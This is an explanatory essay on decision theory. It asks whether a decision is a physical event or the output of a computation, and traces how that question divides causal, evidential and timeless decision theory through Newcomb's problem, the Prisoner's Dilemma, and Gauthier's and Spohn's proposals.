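# Is a decision an event in spacetime or the output of a computation? How the answer divides causal from timeless decision theory

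## Newcomb's problem and two meanings of "the decision"

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what she believes and wants. To compare two options, she has to suppose that she takes one, work out what would follow, and then do the same for the other. A decision theory therefore needs a rule for what to vary between the imagined cases, with everything that doesn't depend on it held fixed. Usually the rule is too obvious to mention. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella imagines having it and not having it, and assumes the same weather in both cases.

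Since the late 1960s philosophers have argued over cases where the rule is not obvious. Causal decision theory compares options by changing a physical act, which one body performs at one place and time. Timeless decision theory, a later rival, compares them by changing the output of the computation that the agent carries out, wherever that computation runs. The first case to divide people was a game with two boxes.

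### The two boxes

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it in 1963 from a friend of Newcomb's and published it in 1969. He returned to it in 1974 and 1993 (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*).

In the now-standard version, an open box holds $1,000 and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"), and she keeps whatever is inside. Before she chooses, a Predictor with an excellent record has forecast her choice. It put the million in the closed box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that she would take both.

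| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The Predictor has already set up the boxes by the time she chooses. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) describes it as having left for its next game. He suggests imagining that the closed box has no back, so that a friend standing behind it can see the contents but cannot signal to her.

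In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) remarks that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus, then lists conditions that close most of the loopholes readers keep finding in Newcomb's problem. The Predictor is part of the physical world and cannot look into the future. Nobody can alter the boxes once the Predictor has filled them. The agent starts deliberating only after that, with ample time and a pencil and paper, and she is free to change her mind. She knows the whole set-up and how accurate the Predictor is, but not what it predicted. She cares only about the money from this one game, so she has no reputation to build for later rounds.

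Newcomb's problem also requires that nothing else the agent knows about herself makes the Predictor more or less reliable in her case. Neal discusses a published story in which the Predictor asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. If she is one and knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, she can work out before choosing that the closed box is empty, so she is no longer facing Newcomb's problem.

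Nozick thought it crucial that the Predictor be almost certain to succeed. Many later writers assume only 90 percent accuracy, and Neal calculates that with these sums the two standard theories recommend different choices at any accuracy above 50.05 percent.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act that would be the best news to learn one had performed. Under causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the act whose physical effects have the highest expected value, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An evidential decision theorist takes only the closed box, because people who do that nearly always turn out to be rich. A causal decision theorist takes both, because nothing she does now can alter a box that the Predictor has already filled, and both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the closed one. In the 2020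 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 39 percent favoured two boxes and 31 percent one.

### What "the decision" refers to

A causal decision theorist who says "nothing she does now" is treating the decision as an event that happens at a particular time. We can call this the event view. At eight in the morning, in a particular room, there is some activity in the agent's brain, her arm moves, and she picks up one box or two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives a precise version of this view, in which to perform an act is to make actual a certain kind of possible world, centred on the agent "at the time and place of his decision problem".

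This leaves open whether the event is the bodily act or the mental event of settling on it, and the two can differ in value. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a driver comes to a flooded stretch of highway. Driving through it may be the best act, since it saves the most time. Deciding to drive through it may still be a poor decision, since for all the driver knows the water is deep enough to swamp the car, in which case the decision will not lead to the act. Some philosophers place the decision earlier. Neal cites Wolfgang Spohn, who holds that the agent had in effect decided before the Predictor made its forecast, because her later deliberation only reveals a view she already held. Neal objects that people do sometimes reconsider a view and change it. All of these positions treat the decision as an event with a place in the order of causes.

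On the computation view, "the decision" means the result of applying the agent's reasoning to the problem. Suppose the Predictor made its forecast by copying that reasoning, step for step, into a machine and running it. The reasoning then took place twice, in the machine last night and in the agent's head this morning. Those are two events, but they have one result, either "one box" or "two boxes". That result is not an event and, like the sum of two numbers, has no location.

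The two views correspond to two meanings of the word "you". *Notes on can you control the past*, a commentary on an essay about copied agents, says that "you" can refer to a single physical instance of your algorithm or to the algorithm itself, which may have instances in many places. Someone who takes "you" to mean the single instance will think it close to magic that she could have any say in what a distant copy does. The views also differ about time. On the event view, the Predictor fixed the contents of the closed box before the decision. On the computation view, it is not clear that "before" applies, because the decision is the shared result of two runs of the computation, and only the runs have dates.

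### Causal graphs and interventions

To state exactly what changes and what stays put, many writers on both sides draw causal graphs. A causal graph is a diagram of variables, its nodes, with arrows between them, and each variable depends on those whose arrows point into it. Salamon (2009), in *Decision theory*, uses a beach:

Season → Sunshine → Number of beach-goers ← Day of the week

The season affects how likely sunshine is, and sunshine and the day of the week affect how many people go to the beach. To evaluate the claim "If last Wednesday had been sunny, there would have been more beach-goers", we keep the day as Wednesday, set the sunshine node to "sunny" regardless of the season, leave every other dependence unchanged, and recalculate the number of beach-goers. This is called an intervention. Sjölander (2026) describes the same step in terms of equations in *A causal modeling perspective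 on decision theory*. Each variable has an equation that determines it from its causes, and intervening on a variable means deleting its equation and substituting a fixed value for the variable in the other equations.

Setting a variable differs from observing it. Suppose half the days fall in summer and half in winter, and the sun shines on 80 percent of summer days and 20 percent of winter days. Someone who wakes up not knowing the date and sees sunshine should raise her probability that it is summer from 50 to 80 percent. If an outside force had switched the sun on instead, she would learn nothing about the season, and her probability should stay at 50 percent. For a given day of the week, the crowd on the beach would be the same size in both cases. EDT treats choosing an option as observing a variable, while CDT treats it as setting one, which is called an intervention in the language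 of graphs.

Sjölander's graph of Newcomb's problem has no arrow from the agent's act to the prediction, because the prediction came first, and none from the prediction to the act, because the agent does not know what the Predictor foresaw. Earlier facts about the agent, such as her age, her education and the decision theory she follows, have arrows to both. An intervention on the act therefore doesn't change the prediction or the money in the boxes.

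But the method of interventions does not specify where to intervene. As Salamon points out, whoever draws the graph still has to pick the node that represents the agent's options, called the choice node. It could be the act, the physical circuitry between the agent's senses and her movements, or the output of a computation, which would have arrows to both the agent's act and the forecast of any accurate Predictor. The arrows from the choice node determine what the agent treats as under her control.

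An intervention cuts the arrows into the choice node, but this doesn't imply that choices lack causes. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a similar graph in which no arrow leads into the season node, even though the Earth's orbit and axial tilt cause the seasons. The omission means only that these background causes don't affect the other variables except through the season.

### What a pocket calculator does

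The computation view distinguishes algorithms from computations. An algorithm is a general procedure, such as multiplication, whose output can vary with its input. A computation is an algorithm with its inputs fixed. Yudkowsky's example is 678 × 987, which has a single output, 669,186, whether or not anyone has worked it out. A physical system implements a computation by carrying it out. A pocket calculator can implement this one, and so can a person working with a pencil or in her head.

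Yudkowsky imagines two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both set to multiply 678 by 987. Someone who trusts the machines but doesn't know the product can read the display in Mongolia and infer what the one on Neptune will show, although no signal passes between them. If a cosmic ray strikes a transistor in the Neptune calculator and it wrongly displays 669,168, the physical event on Neptune is different, but the product of 678 and 987 is the same, and that machine has failed to compute it.

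Yudkowsky warns that paradoxes can follow if someone says "computation" and means "algorithm". An algorithm can give different outputs for different inputs, but a computation includes a specific input, so its output never varies. A person's general way of making up her mind is an algorithm, and that algorithm applied to these two boxes and exactly this evidence is a computation. A perfect copy of her who has seen different evidence runs the same algorithm but a different computation, so the two may well choose differently.

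### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a game from economics and political science, raises the same issue without a Predictor. Two players in separate rooms each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, and they cannot communicate. The numbers below are illustrative, and only their order matters.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 for you, 2 for the other | 0 for you, 3 for the other |
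| You defect | 3 for you, 0 for the other | 1 for you, 1 for the other |

You get 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does. But if both players defect for this reason, they get 1 each instead of the 2 each they would have got by cooperating.

If the players are psychological twins who think alike and know it, each twin's cooperation is strong evidence that the other cooperates too, but does not cause it. Allan Gibbard and William Harper in 1978, and David Lewis in 1979, observed that each twin faces a Newcomb problem in which the other twin's choice corresponds to the contents of the closed box. EDT favours cooperating and CDT favours defecting.

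If the twins are exact copies with exactly the same inputs, the two views disagree about how many decisions they make. On the event view, they make two decisions in separate rooms, and neither affects the other. On the computation view, they make one, which appears in both rooms as 669,186 appears on both displays. The twins may also choose at the same instant, so the disagreement does not depend on one of the events being in the past.

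### An agent who is part of the physical world

It is hard to say which of these things a decision is, and where to find it, because the agent consists of the same matter as her surroundings and obeys the same laws. Yudkowsky writes that physics has "no Cartesian boundary between atoms within the skull and atoms without", and few people in the debate would reject this premise. A complete physical description of the room with the boxes would give the state of every particle at every time, but it would not label any region "agent" or any instant "moment of choice".

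For the event view, this is a difficulty about where the decision begins and ends. Neal mentions Peter Slezak's proposal to build a Predictor that uses brain signals detectable 350 to 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of having decided. Neal thinks it ridiculous to leave the agent less than half a second between prediction and choice, and the proposal does look hopeless as a version of Newcomb's problem. But the timing still makes it hard to say which event is the decision. The signal, the awareness and the arm movement are stages of one continuous process, and nothing in the physics singles out one of them as the choice.

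The computation view has to deal with the same premise. Yudkowsky grants that fundamental physics contains no calculators, but he defends talking about them because it is useful. One can use a graph with a node marked "calculator" to predict what people will see on the screen, much as engineers use a theory of drag to predict how an aeroplane will fly, although drag is not among the basic ingredients of physics. This defence works well for a device built to multiply, with numerals on its keys, but a brain has no such markings. Before anyone can intervene on the output of the agent's computation, someone has to specify which computation her brain is carrying out, and which other pieces of matter, in the Predictor's machine or in the other prisoner's room, are carrying out the same one.

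## 1969 to 2000: the decision as an act at a time

Causal decision theory began as a repair to a formula that Richard Jeffrey published in 1965, which is the core of what is now called evidential decision theory (EDT). The philosophers who repaired it wanted to evaluate an option only by what it brings about. They therefore had to say what an agent can still bring about when she chooses, which meant treating the choice as happening at a particular time.

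### Dominance against expected value

Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, described two rules that conflict. Under the dominance rule, an agent should choose an act if it turns out better than the alternative in every state of the world. Taking both boxes meets this condition because it yields $1,000 more whether the closed box is full or empty. The expected-value rule weights the payoff in each state by that state's probability given the act, and it favors taking only the closed box by a wide margin.

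Dominance reasoning can go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He mistakenly treats passing and failing as fixed, when studying makes passing more likely.

So dominance applies only where the states are independent of the acts, and the two sides mean different things by "independent". The contents of the closed box do not depend causally on the choice, but they do depend on it in the sense that the choice is strong evidence of what they are.

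### The two formulas

EDT values an act A by the formula

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × D(A, S)

The sum runs over the possible states S. P(S | A) is the probability of the state given that the agent does A, and D(A, S) is how desirable it is to do A in that state, here measured in dollars. With a Predictor who is right 99 percent of the time:

V(one box) = 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

V(two boxes) = 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

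In a letter to David Lewis in 1972, Robert Stalnaker suggested replacing the conditional probability with the probability of a conditional sentence. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a paper that first appeared in 1978, worked the idea out. An agent weighing a major decision, they wrote, should ask of each act what would happen if she performed it. Their formula is

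U(A) = Σ P(if I were to do A, S would obtain) × D(A, S)

Let p be the agent's probability that the closed box is full. Since her act has no effect on the box, p is also the probability that it would be full if she took one box, and the probability that it would be full if she took two:

U(one box) = p × $1,000,000

U(two boxes) = p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two boxes come out $1,000 ahead for every value of p.

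The same p appears in both lines only on a particular reading of "if I were to". Someone might well say, "If I were to take one box, the Predictor would have foreseen it, and the million would be there." Philosophers call this a backtracking conditional because it reasons from the act back to something earlier. In his short 1981 paper *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis writes that two-boxers find only the other kind persuasive, which supposes the act and holds earlier facts fixed. The act must have a date for anyone to tell which facts are earlier.

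The theories recommend different choices even when the Predictor is only slightly better than chance. Suppose it is right with probability a, whichever choice the agent makes. Then V(one box) is 1,000,000a, and V(two boxes) is 1,001,000(1 − a) + 1,000a, which simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000a. V(one box) is larger when 2,000,000a exceeds 1,001,000, that is, when a exceeds 0.5005.

Some philosophers hold that if the Predictor in Newcomb's problem is infallible, the choice is between a million dollars and a thousand, so even a causal theorist should take one box. Howard Sobel disagreed, arguing that a one-boxer is certain to get her million but would still have had $1,000 more if she had taken both boxes.

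### Lewis's prisoners

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, reached the same threshold by retelling the Prisoner's Dilemma with Newcomb's boxes. Each of two separated prisoners may take a thousand dollars or leave it, and each also gets a million if and only if the other leaves his thousand. Nothing a prisoner does now affects whether he gets the million.

Only the last of these differs from Newcomb's problem, in which the agent gets the million if and only if someone predicts that she will leave the thousand. Lewis removed the difference in stages. The prediction need not come before the agent's choice, as long as she cannot influence it. Nobody even has to make a prediction if the million depends on some process whose outcome could support one. The best such process is to put a replica of the agent in a replica of her predicament and see what it does. The most readily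 available replica is another person in the same position, such as the other prisoner. That replica is rough, but a rough one will often do because the required accuracy is only just over 50 percent.

Lewis allowed many things to count as a replica of a person, including an atom-for-atom duplicate, a small working model, a pattern of bits in a computer, beads on an abacus and marks on paper. Some of these resemble the person only through a complicated correspondence between their parts and hers. These cases later led others to treat the decision as a computation with many instances, but Lewis regarded even a perfect replica's choice as a separate event in another room. He thought it rational to take the thousand however alike the two prisoners are, and however certain they are of deciding alike, because each would get his million or not regardless of whether he took the thousand.

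### Holding the past fixed

Gibbard and Harper's formula needs a definite answer to every question of the form "what would happen if". Sometimes there may not be one. If I were to toss this coin, would it land heads? Lewis's version of CDT, published in 1981, avoids the difficulty by building causation into the states themselves. He defined a dependency hypothesis, for an agent at a time, as a complete account of how the things she cares about do and do not depend causally on her present acts. The agent spreads her probability over these hypotheses and values an act by

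U(A) = Σ P(K) × D(A, K)

where K runs over the hypotheses. In Newcomb's problem there are two that matter: the box is full whatever she does, or it is empty whatever she does.

The result depends on which states we choose. If the states are whether the Predictor was right or wrong, with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, Lewis's formula gives $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, the same figures as EDT. Lewis would disallow these states because the agent affects whether the prediction was right. If the Predictor predicted that she would take one box, she makes the prediction wrong by taking both. The contents of the box qualify as a state only because she cannot influence them at the time of her act.

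James Joyce's 1999 version of causal decision theory uses imaging, an operation Lewis introduced in 1976. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* identifies the key feature of imaging on an act, which is that it leaves the probability of a state unchanged when the agent is certain that the act has no causal effect on the state.

To see how, suppose the agent thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two, and the Predictor is 99 percent accurate.

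| Possible world | Probability beforehand | Conditioning on one box | Imaging on one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 49.5% | 99% | 50% |
| One box, empty | 0.5% | 1% | 50% |
| Two boxes, full | 0.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Two boxes, empty | 49.5% | 0 | 0 |

Conditioning discards the worlds in which she takes two boxes and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Imaging moves the probability of each discarded world to the most similar remaining world. If "most similar" means "with the same past", the 49.5 percent probability of "two boxes, empty" moves to "one box, empty", and the million is no more likely than before.

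Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, arrived at much the same operation from the study of cause and effect in statistics. His do-operator, written do(X = x), formally represents an intervention on a causal graph. Pearl (2017), in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, calls it a "mini-surgery" on the model. In his formula, the new probability of a world in which X has the chosen value is its old probability divided by P(x | z), where z stands for everything before the act. For "one box, full" this is 0.495 ÷ 0.99, or 50 percent, as in the table.

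Pearl proves that his operator and imaging agree under two conditions. Worlds with the same history must count as equally similar to any given world, and when several worlds are equally similar, they must share the transferred probability in proportion to the probability each already had. The first condition keeps the Predictor's forecast unchanged. It is a stipulation about which worlds are similar, and mathematics alone does not require it. Someone who considered worlds more similar when the same reasoning has the same result in both would transfer the probability to different worlds.

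### The gene and the gum

The case for holding the past fixed seems strongest in medical examples. Imagine a gene that causes both a fondness for chewing gum and a serious illness, while chewing itself does no harm. Suppose half the population carries the gene, 90 percent of carriers and 10 percent of non-carriers chew gum, and the illness strikes 80 percent of carriers and nobody else. Then 72 percent of chewers fall ill, compared with only 8 percent of abstainers. Should someone who enjoys gum give it up?

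Nearly everyone thinks she need not give up gum, since she either already has the gene or doesn't. EDT, applied to these figures, recommends abstaining because that would be strong evidence that she will avoid the illness. CDT recommends chewing if she enjoys it. The causal graph has one arrow from the gene to chewing and another from the gene to the illness. Intervening on chewing removes the first arrow, so the act no longer carries information about the gene, and the probability of illness is 40 percent whether she chews or not.

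Joyce puts his readers in the same situation in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*. On the second page he tells them that everyone who reads as far as page 3 has a "sucker gene" and everyone who stops sooner lacks it. People who go on tend to enjoy the book, and reading it does them no harm. A reader who stops to avoid having the gene makes the gum-chewer's mistake, because stopping doesn't change whether they have it.

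Nozick asked how a case of this kind differs from Newcomb's. In both, the agent's act is correlated with something in the past that matters a great deal to her but that she cannot influence. If it would be silly to give up gum, why is it not silly to give up $1,000? A causal theorist sees no relevant difference between the cases and concludes that the agent should not give up the $1,000 either.

Defenders of EDT tried to reach the accepted medical answer without appealing to causes. Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a gene can influence a deliberate choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires, and that she can know these by introspection. Once she has noticed her craving for gum, chewing it gives her no further evidence about the gene. This argument is called the "tickle defence", after the felt urge. Eells thought it applied to Newcomb's problem too, so that EDT would recommend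 taking both boxes. Critics replied that some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires, and that even an agent who does may not know how they will produce her choice. Simon Huttegger, who developed the approach further in 2023, concedes that EDT and causal decision theory can still disagree if the Predictor knows more about the agent's way of deciding than she does.

That concession suggests one answer to Nozick. The gene acts through a craving, which the agent can notice and set aside before she decides. A good enough Predictor follows her reasoning to its conclusion, including any such step. But a graph whose choice node is the act cannot represent this difference. In both cases it shows a common cause with one arrow into the act, and the intervention cuts that arrow.

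### Before the prediction and after it

Now suppose the agent learns about the game a day early, before the Predictor has studied her. A lawyer offers her a contract that will force her to take only the closed box. She is a causal decision theorist and knows that without the contract she will take both boxes.

Signing is an act too, and CDT evaluates it like any other. The Predictor will take the contract into account, so signing has a causal effect on the forecast. If the Predictor remains 99 percent accurate, signing is worth $990,000 and not signing is worth $11,000, so she should pay up to $979,000 for the contract. The next morning, with the boxes in place, being free to take both is worth $1,000 more under CDT than being bound to take one. She should then pay up to $1,000 to get out of the contract she bought the day before.

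Her desires have not changed in the meantime, and she need not have learned anything surprising. Only the time of the act has changed, from before the forecast to after it. CDT therefore gives someone who faces Newcomb's problem one recommendation for an act on Monday and another for an act on Tuesday.

Causal theorists accept this. As the Stanford Encyclopedia explains, it may be rational to prepare for the game by cultivating a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is irrational when the time comes. An agent who takes both boxes has perhaps prepared badly, but taking both is still right, because causal theorists judge an act by the agent's present circumstances, including any that result from past mistakes. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* gives a parallel from belief. If someone pays you each time you honestly accept the conclusion of a fallacious argument,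 you have reason to want to be gullible, even though the arguments are still fallacious.

The reply is consistent, and it requires a definite moment after the forecast when the agent stops preparing and starts choosing.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Lewis's "Why Ain'cha Rich?" takes its title from a taunt by one-boxers, who ask why two-boxers, if they are so rational, go home with a thousand dollars while one-boxers go home with a million.

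Gibbard and Harper answered that the Predictor rewards irrationality. A good predictor of behaviour can arrange for foolish people to find money waiting, but it doesn't follow that the foolish act was wise. Lewis agreed and added that two-boxers never had the option of a million, because the million was already absent when they chose.

He then asked whether one-boxers ought to accept this defence, and decided, with regret, that they need not. If the defence were neutral, a Predictor should be able to set up the same kind of game against EDT, by announcing that it will leave a million only for people it expects to make whichever choice EDT calls irrational. Suppose that choice is taking one box. The agent then knows that one-boxers almost certainly find a million and two-boxers almost certainly do not, so taking one box is the best news she could have, and EDT calls it rational after all.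 Supposing that the irrational choice is taking two boxes leads to the same contradiction, so no such game is possible. An evidential decision theorist can miss a fortune only if the outcome surprises her, whereas a two-boxer misses one knowingly.

Lewis called the result a standoff, and *Richness and rationality* later defends his view that the taunt does not settle the matter. I think the taunt does show where the two sides disagree. The two-boxer says the million was never available to her. That is true of an act performed after the Predictor has left, but it is true of her decision only if the decision is that act.

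### Which event is the option?

Decision theorists usually start from a list of options and rank them. *Options as mentalia (2026)* notes that there is little work on how an agent comes to have the options she has. Yet the formulas assign a value to any proposition, including ones that no one can now choose to make true. For example, they can assign a high value to the proposition that someone cured cancer two weeks ago.

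Lewis took an agent's options to be the most detailed propositions that she can make true at will. Schwarz points out in *What are our options?* that if I can raise my hand at will, and Julius Caesar did cross the Rubicon, then I can also make it true at will that I raise my hand and Caesar crossed the Rubicon. The second proposition is more detailed, so under Lewis's definition it replaces the first as my option. If raising my hand were a bet that Caesar crossed, the bet would then look certain to win, even if I had no idea whether he did. Schwarz therefore forbids options from including any fact that the agent neither controls nor is certain of.

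Treating bodily movements as options causes problems under that rule. In "Options and the Subjective Ought", a chapter of *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) describes a hiker named Jane who comes to a raging creek. She can ford it, and getting across would be the best outcome, but she seriously doubts that she can. Fording a creek means reaching the other side, so if "fording the creek" is an option, its expected value leaves out the chance that she tries and is swept away. Hedden also imagines a double of Jane who has the same beliefs and desires but cannot cross. It would be odd to tell one of them to ford the creek and the other to go home, when neither can tell which of the two she is.

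He concludes that an agent's options are the decisions she can make at that moment. Jane can decide to ford the creek, and the value of that decision reflects the risk of drowning. Sobel, Paul Weirich and Joyce had earlier made related proposals that identify options with tryings, intentions or decisions. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, gives a more extreme reason for treating options as mental rather than bodily acts. He is not quite certain that he has arms, since he might be a brain in a vat. If raising his arms were an option, it would look attractive simply because it would rule out his being a brain in a vat, which is plainly no reason to raise them.

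Locating the option in the mind still leaves problems. Schwarz borrows Jeffrey's example of a marksman who adjusts his aim to the wind and thereby selects among thousands of slightly different postures. The marksman doesn't have a distinct intention for each posture, at least none that he could describe. A person can also be unsure what she has decided, or whether she has the willpower to decide it. And a demon might be ready to interfere with her brain just before she makes a certain decision, so that her ability to make it depends on something outside her mind. Schwarz adds to the theory a special set of propositions that stand for the available decisions without describing them in physical or functional terms. These propositions make the calculation possible, but an observer couldn't use them to work out which event in the brain to look for.

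The choice between movement and decision does matter to precommitment. Hedden recalls Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which someone offers you a large sum for deciding now to drink a mildly unpleasant poison later, whether or not you then drink it. It seems you can't win the money, because you know that once the payment has been decided you will have no reason to drink, and you can't decide to do what you believe you won't do. A causal decision theorist is in the same position the day before she faces Newcomb's problem. She would like to decide now to take one box, but she expects to take both tomorrow, so she can't make that decision and needs the lawyer.

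Hedden goes further, holding that rationality applies only to what an agent can do at an instant, never to a sequence of acts over time. On that view, an agent who buys the contract on Monday and pays to escape it on Tuesday is not irrational, because neither decision was a mistake. In the game itself, CDT gives the same advice whether the option is the movement of the arm, the trying or the decision. All three come after the Predictor has filled the box, so intervening on any of them doesn't change how much money is inside.

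## 1983 to 2012: moving the decision back to an earlier physical cause

Several writers kept ordinary causation but questioned whether the choice has to come after the forecast. Perhaps an agent who chooses settles a way of reasoning, a disposition or a standing intention. Any of these could exist before the forecast and help to cause it.

### Twenty friends and one answer

In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) describes a Prisoner's Dilemma that he mailed to twenty friends in 1983. The friends could not consult one another. Each replied with a single letter, C for cooperate or D for defect, which counted as a move against each of the other nineteen. Two Cs paid $3 each, two Ds paid $1 each, and a D against a C paid the defector $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each friend would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

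Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector got $43 and each cooperator $15. One defector, Sidney Nagel, lost a night's sleep because he wanted to cooperate but couldn't dismiss the thought that his choice would not affect anyone else's. Another, Scott Buresh, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time. Assuming he was typical, he expected six or seven cooperators and calculated that he would earn about three times as much by defecting.

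Hofstadter thought Buresh had stopped too soon, because if Buresh was typical, the others would do the same calculation. Everyone who understands a valid argument must accept it, so players who rely on reason alone, and who know this about one another, will all send the same letter. They will get either $57 each or $19 each, and a rational player prefers $57. Hofstadter called players who take each other's rationality into account in this way "superrational".

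He denied that this involves any strange causation. Two schoolchildren in distant counties who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, and neither influences the other. If the other children's answers are already on the desk in sealed envelopes, a girl who corrects her 49 to 39 at the last moment changes only her opinion of what the envelopes contain.

The analogy supports the claim that superrational players will agree, but a causal theorist can accept that and add that they will agree to defect. To conclude that they should cooperate, Hofstadter has to compare a world where reason leads everyone to C with one where it leads everyone to D, and at most one of these is possible. The schoolgirl can't settle on 49 just because she would be happier if everyone wrote it. Hofstadter comes close to granting this when he says "choice" is a misleading word for what he demanded in his letter.

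In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, twenty people may each claim a billion dollars, but a claimant gets the money only if no one else claims it. Hofstadter advises each to roll a twenty-sided die and claim only on one particular face, which gives everyone a just under 2 percent chance of getting the money. People object that a player whose roll goes against her has nothing to lose by claiming anyway. He replies that if she does, she never decided to abide by the die. On this view, deciding now about a later act means ruling out a second decision about it.

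### Choosing a disposition

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier treated dispositions as what an agent chooses. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, sets out the argument in two steps. First, it is rational to become a "constrained maximizer", who limits the pursuit of her own preferences when dealing with others who do the same, because such people do better with one another. Second, once she has that disposition, it is rational to act on it. The second step changes the test for a rational act. On the reading in *Preference's Progress* (1991), a choice is rational if it expresses a disposition worth adopting, even when another act would serve the agent's preferences better at the time.

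*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) illustrates the idea with a story adapted from Hume. A farmer's crops ripen next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both would do better by harvesting together. The neighbour will help first only if she expects help in return. But the farmer is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so once his crops are in, helping her would take work and bring him no benefit. If he judges each act by its consequences, he will not help. Both know this, so each harvests alone.

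The neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and the farmer is a poor liar, so only a sincere assurance would persuade her. He can't give one while believing that he will have good reason to break it. Gauthier proposes that he compare whole courses of action. He can choose to assure her sincerely and then help, or to harvest alone. He would do best if he assured her sincerely and then didn't help. That could happen, but he can't choose it as a whole, because a sincere assurance involves intending to keep it. His reason to help when the time comes is that helping is part of the best course he can choose.

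Gauthier imagines an objector who says that the farmer is rational to convince himself that he will have reason to help, but would be irrational to actually help. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, which gave the earlier example of paid gullibility, makes the same objection to Gauthier. Gauthier finds it troubling that someone who successfully acts on her best reasons should have to expect a worse life than she could have had. But he concedes that no account of reasons can remove the problem entirely, because an agent deliberates at different times.

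Everything in the harvest story happens by ordinary causes. The farmer's disposition shows in his manner, and the neighbour notices it and helps. The value of the disposition therefore depends on how easily others can detect it. Suppose that everyone else is a constrained maximizer, and that constrained maximizers always recognise each other and detect an unconstrained player with probability r. With the payoffs from the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma table, a constrained player gets 2. An unconstrained player gets 1 if detected and 3 if not, which averages 3 − 2r. A constrained player therefore does better only when r is above one half.

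Franssen's *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (1994) examines this dependence on how "translucent" the players are. He objects that the argument may work only for one person entering a population of simple rule-followers, not for rational players who are all choosing their dispositions. The calculation above is open to this objection because it takes everyone else's disposition as given.

In *Disposition-Based Decision Theory*, Fisher repairs Gauthier's formulation and compares the result with CDT. Fisher holds that intuitions about cases can't decide between the two theories, and prefers the disposition-based one because it better serves the purposes for which people use the notion of rationality. In Newcomb's problem, the theory evaluates dispositions at a "critical point" before the Predictor's visit, so it recommends taking one box. But if the Predictor worked from a record of the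 world made before the agent was born, the critical point would have to come before that record, when the only dispositions to evaluate would belong to whatever later produced her.

### The act as an intervention

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek argued that much of the dispute between CDT and EDT is misplaced. The two theories differ over whether to condition on the event of taking one box or on an intervention, an action that brings that event about. *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, by Stern, explains that intervening in this sense means, very roughly, making yourself act by means that no other factor under consideration causes. Such an intervention carries no information about the forecast, so conditioning on it favours taking both boxes.

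An agent may have no such intervention available. Schwarz, in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, describes a case in which the agent's disposition fully determines what she does, and the Predictor makes mistakes only because it can't see that disposition perfectly. No independent factor influences her act, so she cannot intervene in the technical sense, but she still has a decision to make, as a robot does. Even where there is an independent factor, it may have nothing to do with her choosing. For example, random electromagnetic fluctuations in her muscles would satisfy the definition of an intervention, but she has no control over them.

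Stern defends the approach by adding further conditions on what counts as a genuine choice, such as that the agent must be certain of her chances of choosing each option. He allows that someone who finds these conditions too demanding could use them to argue against CDT's recommendations.

### Spohn's extra node

Wolfgang Spohn had published an account close to Glymour and Meek's in the 1970s, and for decades he was a convinced two-boxer. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he reports that the two-boxer's usual excuse, that the game rewards irrationality, had come to sound "self-pitying" to him. He argues there that a causal decision theorist should take one box.

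He starts from the standard graph:

Act → Money ← Prediction

With no arrow between the act and the prediction, an intervention on the act favours both boxes, as before.

Spohn observes that most writers call the first node a decision when it is only an action. The action has a cause, namely the complex of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention to act. He calls this complex the agent's decision situation and gives it a node of its own, with arrows to both the act and the prediction:

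Decision situation → Act → Money

Decision situation → Prediction → Money

The decision situation is now the choice node. Spohn argues from the graph without numbers, but the 99 percent Predictor used earlier can illustrate the argument. If the node is set to a state that ends in the intention to take one box, the agent takes one box, and the Predictor, who has picked up signs of the same state, foresees this with probability 0.99. If the node is instead set to a state that ends in the intention to take both, the closed box is full only if the Predictor has made a mistake. The first state is therefore worth $990,000 and the second $11,000.

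These figures are the same as EDT's, but they come from an intervention, and every arrow runs forward in time from cause to effect. A causal theorist therefore accepts the arithmetic and can object only to where the choice node is placed.

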